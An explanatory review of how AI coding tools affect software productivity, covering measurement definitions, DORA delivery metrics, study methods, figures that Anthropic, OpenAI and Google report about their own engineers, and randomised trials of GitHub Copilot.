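# AI coding tools and software productivity: what is claimed, what is measured, and how skill and organisation affect the gap

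## How software is produced and how productivity is measured

AI coding tools use large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and code, to write and change software. They came into wide use in 2022. Developers and their employers often report large productivity gains, while researchers who measure the gains usually find smaller ones, particularly when they count released software and not just written code. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because people use "productivity" to mean different quantities, measured at different points between a customer's request and a working product.

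### One feature, from request to operation

Suppose a company sells office furniture online, and its business customers ask for invoices they can download. Someone at the company writes up the request as an issue, which is an entry in a shared list of work. In the comments below it, people discuss what the feature should do, such as whether the invoice must show the buyer's tax number and how to handle an order that the customer has partly returned. Their answers form the specification, and no one has written any code yet.

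A developer then takes the issue and opens a branch, a separate line of the codebase where she can work without disturbing her colleagues. As she writes the code, she groups related changes into commits, which are saved, reversible sets of changes with short descriptions. When the feature works on her machine, she opens a pull request, which proposes adding the whole change to the shared code. In code review, a colleague reads the change and approves it, requests a revision or rejects it. Automated tests, small programs that check whether the software still behaves correctly, typically run on the pull request too. If the reviewer approves the change and the tests pass, someone merges it into the main branch.

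Customers cannot get invoices until the team releases and deploys the merged code. To release it, the team packages the code, usually with a version number and a list of changes. To deploy it, the team puts it into production, the live system that customers use. A company that runs a website may deploy many times a day and never number its versions, while the maker of a phone app sends out numbered releases. After deployment, the team operates the software, which means watching for errors, repairing what breaks and maintaining the invoice code for as long as the feature exists.

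In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) treat this route as a hierarchy of six layers, each built from units of the one before: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, whole projects and releases. They study developers on GitHub, the dominant platform for storing and sharing code, which logs commits and pull requests automatically. Researchers can count millions of such records, known as telemetry, but the records capture much less of the discussion about the tax number or the hour a reviewer spends working out what a change does.

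### Three generations of tools

Autocomplete tools came first. GitHub Copilot, launched in June 2022, suggested the next lines of code as the developer typed, and the developer accepted a suggestion with a keystroke or ignored it. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, and many developers began to paste code in and out of chatbots. By September 2023, Copilot and Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, had their own chat windows. Demirer and colleagues do not treat chatbots as a separate generation of tools, because people use them on many platforms and for many tasks other than coding.

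Interactive agents, which some papers call "sync agents", arrived around the start of 2025. The developer describes a task in words, then watches, steers and approves while the agent searches the codebase, edits several files, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports that Cursor introduced agent features in November 2024 and made them the default in February 2025. Claude Code, made by Anthropic, does similar work from a command line.

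With an autonomous agent (called an "async agent" in some papers), the developer hands over a whole task and leaves the agent to work on it alone. GitHub introduced one on 19 May 2025. A developer assigns an issue to it as she would to a colleague, and the agent works on a rented cloud machine and returns a draft pull request for a person to review. OpenAI's Codex began offering the same kind of service that month.

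Demirer and colleagues note that the line between interactive and autonomous agents has blurred, since Codex and Claude Code can work either way. The two terms describe ways of working more than products. The models inside the products also changed. Claude Code users got Anthropic's Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.5 in November. *Are You Getting Your Money's Worth from AI?*, Shore's essay for engineering managers, dates a big rise in coding ability to Opus 4.5. Two studies of Claude Code a year apart may therefore cover rather different tools.

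### Four things called productivity

People use the word for time per task, for activity, for delivered output and for value to users.

Time per task sounds simple, but someone has to decide when the clock stops. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, count all the time a developer spends on an issue, including the revisions that a reviewer asks for. An experiment that stops when the code passes a set of automated tests leaves those revisions out. Becker and colleagues express the effect of AI as

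S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

so that −50% means half the time and +100% means twice the time. Time and speed are easy to confuse here. A task that takes 50% less time goes twice as fast, and headlines about tools that make developers "50% faster" do not always make clear which of the two they mean.

Activity means counts of lines, commits or pull requests. The data are plentiful and easy to collect, but none of these units has a fixed size. Shore points out that a pull request can hold ten lines or ten thousand, depending on the person or tool that opens it. Lines of code are worse, because fewer can be better. *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* (2026), a catalogue of common measurement mistakes, gives the example of a developer who replaces 2,000 tangled lines with 200 clean ones. This improves the software but counts as a loss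 of output.

Delivered output (resolved issues, features in production and releases) is closer to what customers get. Shore (2026) acknowledges in *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed* that it still lacks a standard unit, because features vary in size and bugs in difficulty. Releases are also rare. Most developers on GitHub create none in a given week, which makes estimates noisier.

Shore defines productivity as value produced divided by money spent. Under this strict definition, a team can deliver features twice as fast and be no more productive if nobody wants them. Value is the hardest of the four to observe. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), the annual survey report of a research group at Google Cloud, notes that a product's main value becomes clear only once people can use it. Researchers therefore use substitutes. Demirer and colleagues use downloads and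 numbers of ratings in app stores, while DORA asks the people who build a product how well it serves its users.

Activity can increase while output stays the same. Suppose the furniture company's developers resolve eight issues in March through eight pull requests and put out one release. In April they get an AI tool and start to split each change into two pull requests. The invoice feature, for instance, arrives as one pull request that stores the tax number and another that draws the page. They again resolve eight issues of about the same size and put out one release. Pull requests per developer have doubled, but delivered output has not changed, and the total number of lines may be the same.

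Splitting the same work into smaller changes raises the number of commits or tickets without producing more software. Many teams split changes because small ones are easier to review and undo, but people who know that management counts their commits or tickets have another motive. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Counts can also understate output. If an agent combines five small fixes into a single pull request, the count falls even though the software improves just as much.

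### The delivery measures

The industry has a common vocabulary for the later stages of software development, from commit to production. It comes from DORA, originally short for DevOps Research and Assessment. In *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics*, Harvey sets out five measures in two groups.

| Measure | Meaning | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Change lead time | Time from a commit to its deployment in production | Throughput |
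| Deployment frequency | Number of deployments in a period, or the time between them | Throughput |
| Failed deployment recovery time | Time to recover from a deployment that fails and needs immediate action | Throughput |
| Change failure rate | Share of deployments that need immediate action afterwards, such as a reversal or an urgent fix | Instability |
| Deployment rework rate | Share of deployments that nobody planned and that follow from an incident in production | Instability |

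Delivery throughput is how much change a team gets into production and how quickly, and delivery instability is how often that change fails or causes unplanned work. Suppose a team deploys 40 times in a month. If four of those deployments need urgent repair, the change failure rate is 10%, and if six are unplanned fixes for incidents, the rework rate is 15%. Because both are ratios, they can stay the same while the amount of repair work grows. If the team goes to 80 deployments a month and the failure rate stays at 10%, it has eight failures to deal with instead of four.

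Lead time is measured from the commit, so it excludes the weeks that the invoice request sat in a list and the hours the developer spent on the code before she first committed it. A tool that shortened only those hours would not change lead time. Deployment frequency can be inflated, as in the furniture company example, because a team that deploys every merged pull request separately can double the figure by splitting its changes.

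DORA now groups recovery time under throughput, whereas its older scheme had four measures and put recovery under stability. According to Harvey's *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (2026), DORA narrowed the recovery measure in 2023 to failures caused by a software change, so a power cut at a data centre no longer counted. In 2024 it added the rework rate. According to *DORA 2025* (2025), a guide to the new scheme by the analyst firm RedMonk, the change failure rate had never fitted well statistically with the other three measures, and DORA then moved recovery time to throughput. "Stability" figures from before and after 2024 therefore cover different measures.

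A company can compute all five measures from its own logs, but DORA's annual figures are self-reported through a questionnaire. Harvey also advises teams to apply the measures to one application at a time, because a phone app and a mainframe system have little in common.

### What each kind of study can establish

To say that AI changed any of these numbers, a researcher needs to know what the number would have been without AI. Comparing June's number with January's doesn't show this if the company hired twelve engineers in between. Comparing people who chose the tool with people who did not doesn't show it either, because early adopters may well have been more productive to begin with (a selection effect).

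A randomised trial removes selection bias by letting chance decide which tasks are done with AI. Becker and colleagues, who work at the evaluation organisation METR, asked 16 experienced developers to list real issues from open-source projects they knew well and to forecast how long each would take. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each issue. Chance alone determined how the 246 tasks, hard and easy, were divided between the two conditions, so AI is the likely cause of any difference in average time that is too large for chance to explain. Each developer worked under both conditions, which cancels out differences in speed between developers. The developers also defined the tasks before the coin flip, so nobody could make the tool look better by splitting one task into two.

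In trials of AI coding tools, developers know whether they are using AI and may behave differently because of it. The results may not apply to other people, projects or tools. *Quantitative Methods*, a lesson on experiments for software engineers, says that most trials in the field are too small to detect anything but large effects, so a null result may only mean that the trial had too few participants. A trial that randomises single tasks also provides little evidence of how AI affects a team's review queue, because tasks done with and without AI share the same queue.

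Most organisations don't assign tools at random, so researchers often use difference-in-differences. Suppose projects that adopt a tool go from 40 commits a month to 60, while similar projects without it go from 40 to 50. The adopters gained 20, but 10 of those probably reflect something that affected everyone, so the estimated effect is the remaining 10. In the staggered version, projects adopt at different dates, so a project that adopts in March can serve until then as a comparison for one that adopted the previous October.

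He and colleagues apply this method to 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, and 1,380 similar projects that never adopted it. They date each adoption from the first Cursor configuration file in the project's history. Using only the months without Cursor, they fit a model that predicts a project's outcomes from its usual level, monthly changes common to all projects, and measured traits such as age and number of contributors. They use the model to predict what each adopter would have done without Cursor. Their estimate of the effect is the average difference between the actual and predicted outcomes.

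The estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the tool. Researchers can't check this directly, but they can check whether the groups followed similar trends before adoption. If they did, the assumption is more believable, though still unproven. A new lead developer who introduced Cursor and also made the project more ambitious would still distort the estimate. He and colleagues estimate the effect of Cursor compared with ordinary practice, which may already have included other AI tools.

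A matched event study follows individual adopters through time. Demirer and colleagues pair each developer who adopts a tool with one who had a similar record of commits, then track the difference within each pair from 11 weeks before adoption to 30 weeks after. Developers tend to try new tools when they are busy, so the partner must also have opened a pull request on the matching date. The partner's data come from exactly one year earlier, because by 2025 a developer with no visible AI use might have been using it privately. This means that anything else that changed between the two years can affect the estimate. As a check, the researchers run the same procedure on tools that contain no AI, where a large "effect" would mean that the method was picking up busy developers.

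Their percentages are averages that count each developer equally, whatever her output. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined total rises by about 11%, from 101 to 112.

A survey is enough to answer some questions about AI coding tools. Only developers can say whether they trust the code an agent writes, what frustrates them about it or how worn out they are. A survey can show how common such views are in a population if the sample resembles that population, which even a large sample may not. *Qualitative Methods*, a companion lesson on interviews and surveys, warns that if one person in ten answers, the other nine may think differently. Questions about hours saved are harder to answer because a developer has to estimate how her week would have gone without the tool, often when the tool is still new and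 her manager chose it.

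## What companies report about their own engineers

The largest productivity figures come from companies that build and sell AI coding tools and use them on their own software. Anthropic and OpenAI each published several sets of figures in 2026, and Google has begun to publish some too. The companies measure different things: the share of code that AI writes, the amount of code each engineer merges, the tasks that agents finish alone, and the extra output that employees believe they get. One measure can rise sharply while another barely changes.

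### The share of code written by AI

By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, according to its essay *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. The Decoder, a technology news site, put the share at over 90% in its headline about the essay. In January 2026, Anthropic's product announcement *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* had given a range of 70–90% for code written "with Claude Code assistance", a looser category than code Claude wrote.

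The share of code written by AI can vary widely depending on what is counted. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and that autumn he said this had come true inside the company. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, disputed this in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*. It estimated that Claude wrote about 50% of merged lines across Anthropic at the time, with a minority of teams near 90%. Counting every useful script, including those run once and thrown away, would bring the share closer to 90%. Claude's share has grown a lot since then, but the figure still depends on what is counted.

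Even an exact share implies no particular speedup. Suppose an engineer used to write 1,000 lines a week by hand, and AI now writes 90% of her code. If h is the number of lines she still writes herself and s is the AI's share, then

total lines = h ÷ (1 − s)

An AI tool can write 90% of an engineer's code whether or not her output rises. If she used to write 1,000 lines a week and still writes that many by hand, the total is now 10,000, which looks like a tenfold gain. If she writes only 100 by hand, the total is still 1,000, and she may finish on Tuesday or spend the rest of the week checking the 900 lines the tool wrote.

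Redwood Research adds that AI makes very low-value code easy to produce, so people write much more of it, and AI's share of the code rises far more than useful output does. It guessed that a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive. A reader objected in the comments that engineers answer for whatever they merge, so a gain below fourfold would be surprising unless the quality of merged code had dropped sharply. But code can be sound and still have little value. Anthropic says its staff use Claude for exploratory tools and long-postponed clean-up that nobody would otherwise have done. This work has some value, though presumably less than the work those engineers used to prioritise.

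### Lines and pull requests per engineer

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Elsewhere, Anthropic's essay uses 2021–2025 as the baseline, which is a different comparison because output was already climbing in 2025.

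The eightfold figure also does not fit well with the 80% share. If people still wrote 20% of eight times as much code, they would be writing 1.6 times as much by hand as in 2024, yet some engineers at the company say they have stopped writing code altogether. At The Decoder's figure of 90%, they would be writing 0.8 times as much by hand, which is easier to believe. This calculation is rough because the eightfold figure describes a typical engineer, while the share describes the whole company.

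One reason for the extra lines is that AI tends to write longer code. Among customers of DX, which sells engineering metrics, the median pull request grew 64%, from 44 lines to 72, between July 2025 and June 2026, according to the company's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size*. If engineers also merged 67% more pull requests of this larger size, they would merge about 2.7 times as many lines as before.

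In its January announcement, Anthropic reports a 67% increase in pull requests per engineer per day. This is much smaller than the eightfold rise in lines of code, partly because the figure is older. Anthropic describes pull requests as a close proxy for what teams care about, such as shipping features and fixing bugs, but offers no data to support this. In the same announcement, it advertises a dashboard where customers can count the pull requests they make with Claude Code.

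Both figures compare Anthropic with its own past, without a comparison group, so they also reflect changes in staff and projects. They account for time spent on code review because they divide by an engineer's whole working day. They can't show whether reviewers now read less carefully, and The Decoder reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. An automated Claude reviewer also reads every proposed change. After testing it on past changes, Anthropic estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

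Rework inflates both counts. If an agent introduces a bug in April and repairs it in May, Anthropic merges two changes for one working feature. Neither count reflects what the company spends on AI.

### Tasks that agents complete alone

OpenAI has gone beyond counting code and estimated how often agents finish the work that researchers give them. Its latest estimates appeared on 18 November in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which has the subtitle *The jagged frontier*. The company sorts tasks by how long a person would need for them. It then estimates the share that agents completed with no human intervention, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these results:

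| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied widely with the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs (watching for faults while a new model learns) and 25% of tasks that involved the code that runs finished models to answer users' requests. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the second result as a 75% failure rate, but that 75% can include tasks that an agent finished after a person stepped in.

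OpenAI described an earlier version of its method in September, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). An AI classifier examined researchers' sessions with agents and judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI kept only the tasks for which it could find a real outcome, and omitted data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users from its graph of success rates. It updated the method for the November comparison, so the September graphs and the November figures do not form a single series.

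Leaving out uncertain outcomes may overstate the agents' success rate. If a researcher abandons an agent's attempt without saying so, the outcome may be unclear, and failures may be left out this way more often than successes.

Researchers also chose which tasks to delegate, and their choices changed during the year. Suppose agents consistently succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks. If monitoring grows from 10% of the delegated tasks to 40%, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. Something like this may have happened, since OpenAI noted in September that agents' monitoring work had grown markedly since January. But researchers were also delegating longer and higher-level tasks, and harder tasks would lower the rate. OpenAI warns that changes in delegation may account for some of the improvement.

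A success rate is still some way from a time saving. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, the agent succeeds with probability p, and the researcher spends c hours on briefing it and checking the result. If she has to do the whole task herself whenever the agent fails, then

average hours saved = pT − c

For a three-hour task with half an hour of briefing and checking, an agent that succeeds 46% of the time saves the researcher about 53 minutes on average, and one that succeeds 23% of the time saves about 11. At 25%, the rate for serving code, using the agent takes longer on average than doing the task herself once briefing and checking exceed 45 minutes. The saving could be larger, because a failed attempt often contains something useful and a small correction can fix it. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least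 one human intervention. The saving could also be smaller if the researcher accepts flawed work and has to repair it weeks later.

These agents are expensive. OpenAI valued the median researcher's use in October at $2,400 a day at the prices it charges customers, about four times its figure for mid-August. That comes to $600,000 over 250 working days. For a researcher at the 90th percentile, it was $23,000 a day. OpenAI does not pay its own list prices, but a customer working the same way would pay something close to them. Shore defines productivity as value divided by money spent, so by his definition a company could save its researchers many hours and still become less productive.

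Anthropic reports that in May 2026 Claude Code succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic used another copy of Claude to judge the sessions, and counted a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted and needed no corrections. The 76% is not comparable with OpenAI's 46%, because Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are and OpenAI sorts them by human hours.

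Anthropic has since tried to measure how much of its whole research and development effort AI leads, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 explains the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into a tree of categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate instance of Claude rated the AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. By August Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, and none of the work was fully autonomous. The measure describes who does the work, so it does not show whether the work got faster.

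Google's figures have reached a wider audience mainly through *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), a commentary on internal data from OpenAI and Google. Naam looks at how long a task can be before agents' success rate falls below 80%. A projection from public benchmarks gave 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real requests are messy. Some real requests may also be impossible for anyone, which would make the agents look worse than they are. Even so, a manager who reads that agents complete nearly half of three-hour tasks could badly overestimate what she can hand over without checking.

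### What employees believe they gain

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that their output with Mythos Preview, a model that staff had before the public did, was about four times what it would have been without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower but finds the estimate plausible.

The company had also surveyed staff for a risk report in February, and METR (2026) criticised that survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. The calibration problem also applies to the March poll and to most surveys in which people estimate the time they save.

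OpenAI instead asked 101 people what share of their team's headcount they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Taken literally, this means six people with the agents are worth ten without them, a gain of about 67% per person. The answer is hard to compare with Anthropic's fourfold estimate, because a team without frontier agents might still have older ones. But people may be more careful when asked to trade away colleagues than when asked how much faster they feel.

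Employees' estimates for single jobs are larger. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic got a more reliable product in return for computing and the engineer's attention, but it did not save four years of labour, because nobody there would have spent four years on those errors.

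### Privileged access and commercial interest

Despite these gaps, outside researchers would struggle to replace the companies' figures. AI developers use the newest models first and heavily. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of Codex usage by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, who were OpenAI staff or paid academic contractors, found that use was nearly universal inside the company and lower and more uneven outside it. In June 2026 the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output as in November 2025. A study of ordinary firms using last year's tools could easily miss gains that these researchers already have. The companies can also see private work. Anthropic and OpenAI can look in their session logs for when an engineer gives up on an agent and takes over, which public GitHub records don't show.

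Some of the companies' evidence does not depend on anyone's opinion of the tools. At OpenAI, researchers now post fewer questions in a main technical support channel, and one team stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting. OpenAI also reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although the computing power available to them had grown too.

The companies have also published some unflattering results. OpenAI reported the 25% success rate for serving code, and its researchers complained to interviewers about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgment. But OpenAI sells Codex and Anthropic sells Claude Code, and each company decides which measures to publish and when. Companies that don't sell coding models have less at stake, although they too may want to impress investors. One of them, Spotify, has reported that its code changes doubled.

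The one good outside look at a company's internal evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access. According to The Rundown AI's summary, the main result was that the benchmark performance of Anthropic's models on clearly defined tasks was improving almost twice as fast as in the past. The central estimate was 1.9 times the earlier pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The estimate measures research progress, which also depends on ideas and computing power, so the gain in coding speed could be much larger. METR had no control group, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

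## Randomised experiments that found faster work

A company's record of rising output can't show what the same engineers would have produced without AI. Between 2022 and 2024, several groups of researchers ran randomised experiments to find out, and these produced the early optimistic figures. The experiments mainly tested autocomplete tools, so the figures are for an older technology than the agents engineers use in late 2026.

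### A web server in 71 minutes

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) report the best-known figure, a 55.8% cut in the time taken to complete a task, in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. In May and June 2022, just before GitHub Copilot became generally available, they hired 95 freelance programmers through Upwork. They randomly assigned 45 to use Copilot and let the other 50 use anything else, including web searches.

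Every participant was asked to write a toy web server in JavaScript. It had to read the text of a request and return the right text, such as the contents of a file or an error code, but didn't have to handle real network traffic. Participants started from a skeleton codebase with 12 automated tests and were timed until their code passed all 12. Those who finished took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 minutes without it.

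The 95% confidence interval for the time saved, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, is 21% to 89%. In terms of speed, the Copilot group worked 2.26 times as fast, with an interval from about 1.3 to about 9 times. The averages also leave out 25 people who never finished, 10 with Copilot and 15 without, so the people who finished in each group may not be comparable, despite random assignment. If Copilot helped some slow programmers finish a task they would otherwise have abandoned, their long times would count only in the Copilot group, and the true saving would be larger than 55.8%. Other patterns of dropping out would make it smaller.

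Even a precise estimate would apply only to a narrow kind of work. The programmers were paid more for finishing sooner, from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. They had no existing product to understand, no colleague reviewed their code and nobody had to maintain it afterwards. Simple web servers are also a common exercise, and Copilot was trained on a huge collection of public code.

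Peng and colleagues warned that the result might not apply to other tasks or to large shared projects, and they did not measure code quality. They added that a gain of this size across all US programmers would notably affect economic growth. The result became more widely known than the warning. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023), a paper on Copilot's economic impact, cited it a year later as evidence of a "dramatic impact". Some other early trials of short tasks found savings nearly as large. In a six-week trial at ANZ Bank in Australia, about 100 programmers solved algorithm puzzles in Python in about 42% less time with Copilot.

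### A harder task at Google

Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, built on the web server experiment with a task meant to be closer to everyday work at Google. In the summer of 2024 they recruited 96 of the company's full-time software engineers and randomly assigned half to work with three AI features switched on. One completed code as the engineer typed, another adapted pasted code to its new surroundings, and the third changed selected code according to a written instruction.

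The engineers received an unfinished change of ten files and 474 lines and had to turn it into a service that records messages from a fictional product. That meant searching Google's codebase, writing and editing code, updating the build files and repairing tests. They knew the company's systems but had never seen this code. The task was complete when all the tests passed.

On average the engineers took 96 minutes with AI and 114 without it. Individual times ranged from 4 to 271 minutes, so a few unusually fast or slow engineers could easily shift the averages. By chance, 44% of the AI group normally coded for five or more hours a day, against 28% of the control group, and people who coded that much took about 32% less time on the task. After adjusting for such differences, Paradis and colleagues estimate that AI cut the time by about 21%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 40% less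 time to 3% more. The difference was statistically significant only before the adjustment, which is easy to miss in the paper's abstract.

Both trials' confidence intervals include a saving of 30%, so their results are more compatible than they appear from the headline figures. Paradis and colleagues think their estimate is lower mainly because the participants differed, since freelancers on Upwork vary much more in experience than Google's staff. The tools and the task also differed, and one trial of each kind isn't enough to separate the effects of these differences.

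### Three companies, 4,867 developers

In a third set of experiments, developers did their normal work. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses data from Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer. The companies ran the experiments to help decide whether to adopt Copilot, and shared the data afterwards. All three used the autocomplete version of Copilot from 2022 and 2023.

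In September 2022, Microsoft randomly chose half of its participants and told them by email that they could sign up for Copilot. It randomised some participants individually and others by team. Accenture offered Copilot to 61% of its participants, all in Southeast Asia, in July 2023. It also trained them and asked managers to encourage them. The manufacturer invited everyone, but in a random order over six weeks, so teams with early access could be compared with teams still waiting.

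Only 8.5% of the treatment group at Microsoft signed up for Copilot in the first two weeks, and take-up reached 42.5% only after two reminders in February 2023. The control group gained access in April, earlier than planned, because developers had heard about the tools and were asking for them. There was therefore only a short period in which one group used Copilot heavily and the other did not.

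Cui and colleagues wanted to know the effect of using Copilot, but the companies had randomised only the offer. Comparing users with non-users would bring back the selection effect. They therefore kept the comparison between the randomly chosen groups and scaled it up:

effect on users = difference in output between the groups ÷ difference in the share using Copilot

In the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, developers who had been offered Copilot completed 3.9% more pull requests than the control group. The corresponding estimate for developers who used it is 22%, which implies that the share using Copilot averaged only about 18 percentage points higher in the offered group than in the control group. The estimate for users assumes that an offer has no effect on people who don't take it up. Scaling up the effect also scales up its uncertainty, from about 4 percentage points to 22.

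Cui and colleagues' main results cover a longer period and give more weight to the weeks when the gap in use was widest. The standard error in the table shows how far chance would typically move each estimate.

| Company | Developers analysed | Extra pull requests among users | Standard error (percentage points) | Approximate 95% interval | Weight in pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | 27.4% | 12.9 | 2% to 53% | 64% |
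| Accenture | 316 | 17.9% | 18.7 | −19% to 55% | 30% |
| Manufacturer | 3,030 | 54.0% | 42.6 | −30% to 138% | 6% |
| Pooled | 4,867 | 26.1% | 10.3 | 6% to 46% | 100% |

The pooled figure is an average weighted by 1 ÷ (standard error)², so a company with twice the standard error gets a quarter of the weight. The manufacturer supplied 62% of the developers but has little influence on the result, because its early teams got access only a few weeks before its late ones. Accenture supplied 6% of the developers but has almost a third of the weight. The total of 4,867 developers therefore makes the evidence sound stronger than it is. Most of the result depends on about 1,500 people at Microsoft, which owns GitHub and employs two of the study's authors.

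The estimate varies considerably with the choice of analysis. Without the extra weight for weeks with a wide gap in use, the pooled gain is 18.7%, but the standard error is 15.1 points, so the result is compatible with no effect. Cui and colleagues also report an earlier trial at Accenture, which the company abandoned in April 2023 after laying off 42% of the participants. Among the 204 who remained, Copilot users completed an estimated 39% fewer pull requests, although the standard error was almost as large as the estimate and the records of who used the tool were incomplete. Including this trial lowers the main pooled estimate to 21.3%.

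When Cui and colleagues ignored the random assignment and used difference-in-differences at the same three companies, they found a much smaller gain of 6.2%. They consider the experimental figure more credible, but the two methods also cover somewhat different developers. The experimental figure applies to those who took up Copilot because they were offered it, and they may have had more or less to gain than the average adopter.

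A manager considering such a tool may care more about the effect of offering it. Across Microsoft and Accenture, in the months before the control groups gained access, that effect was 4.7%, with a standard error of 3.6 points. It was low mainly because so few people had started using Copilot, and take-up would be much higher now.

### Why the companies differ, and why pull requests stand in for tasks

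The standard errors are large enough that chance alone could explain the spread between the estimates of 18%, 27% and 54%. Cui and colleagues suggest several other reasons, but cannot test them with only three companies. Accenture's developers work for clients in many industries and may use rarer programming languages, on which Copilot had less training data. Accenture's managers pushed people to use Copilot, whereas the developers who answered Microsoft's email may have been those who expected to benefit. Copilot also probably improved between the first and last experiments.

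Pull requests also mean different things at the three companies. Before the experiments, developers in Microsoft's control group completed an average of 0.86 a week, while those in Accenture's completed 0.13, or about one every eight weeks. Cui and colleagues explain that Accenture's changes go into a client's live software and must pass several stages of checking. They therefore express each effect as a percentage of the company's starting level. In absolute terms, the estimated gain per developer is about one extra pull request a month at Microsoft and about one a year at Accenture.

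The company experiments count pull requests because developers in a company do different jobs, so there is no common task to time. A pull request at least marks work that its author considers ready for others, and its usual size is fairly stable within one company. Commits and builds (attempts to turn the code into a running program) come earlier and may reflect a style of working. Copilot users made 38% more builds but only 14% more commits, and the increase in commits could easily be due to chance. They may have accepted suggestions and then run the program to see whether it worked.

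Copilot may still have changed how people divided their work into pull requests. The counts are also noisy, because most developers complete no pull requests in a given week. Even at Microsoft, only 37% of the weekly counts were above zero, while one developer recorded 892 in one week. Cui and colleagues capped extreme values, but the remaining variation explains why the interval is so wide even with thousands of developers.

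A smaller field trial shows how hard it is to detect an effect in such data. For *Dear Diary*, Butler, Suh and colleagues (2024) gave Copilot to randomly chosen engineers at a large software company for three weeks. After they excluded people who dropped out or broke the rules, 35 engineers with Copilot and 29 without it remained. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) lists the trial among those that found no significant change in merged pull requests. A trial this small would probably not have detected a gain of 26%.

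### Timed tasks against ordinary work

The 55.8% figure is a reduction in time and the 26% figure is an increase in output, so they aren't directly comparable, though people often compare them. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, does this when it says that Cui and colleagues "roughly halved" the earlier figure. Someone who needs 55.8% less time for each task can finish 126% more tasks per hour, so in the same units the later figure is about a fifth of the earlier one. Google's 21% saving in time converts to about 27% more tasks per hour, which is close to the result of Cui and colleagues.

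That match may be a coincidence, because one figure covers an hour of coding and the other covers a whole working week. A developer also attends meetings, reads other people's code and discusses what to build. Suppose she spends 40% of her week on coding that Copilot speeds up. If the tool cut that time by 55.8% and she spread the saved time over all her work in the usual proportions, she would finish about 29% more tasks. So the freelancers' and companies' results could both be accurate.

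A set task gives the clearest timing because everyone has the same starting point and the same goal, but it leaves out much of a normal job. The participants in both timed trials worked on unfamiliar code, where a tool's suggestions are probably more useful than they are to someone who has maintained a system for years. They didn't need a reviewer's approval, and mistakes that the tests missed had no consequences for them. In a trial that lasts an afternoon, a shortcut counts as time saved even if it would cause trouble six months later.

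When a company randomly assigns access to an AI coding tool, developers still work on familiar code, with their usual interruptions and reviewers. But the amount of work isn't fixed, so the extra changes made with the tool may be smaller or less useful. Cui and colleagues found no sign that quality had fallen at Microsoft. At Accenture, a smaller share of builds succeeded among Copilot users.

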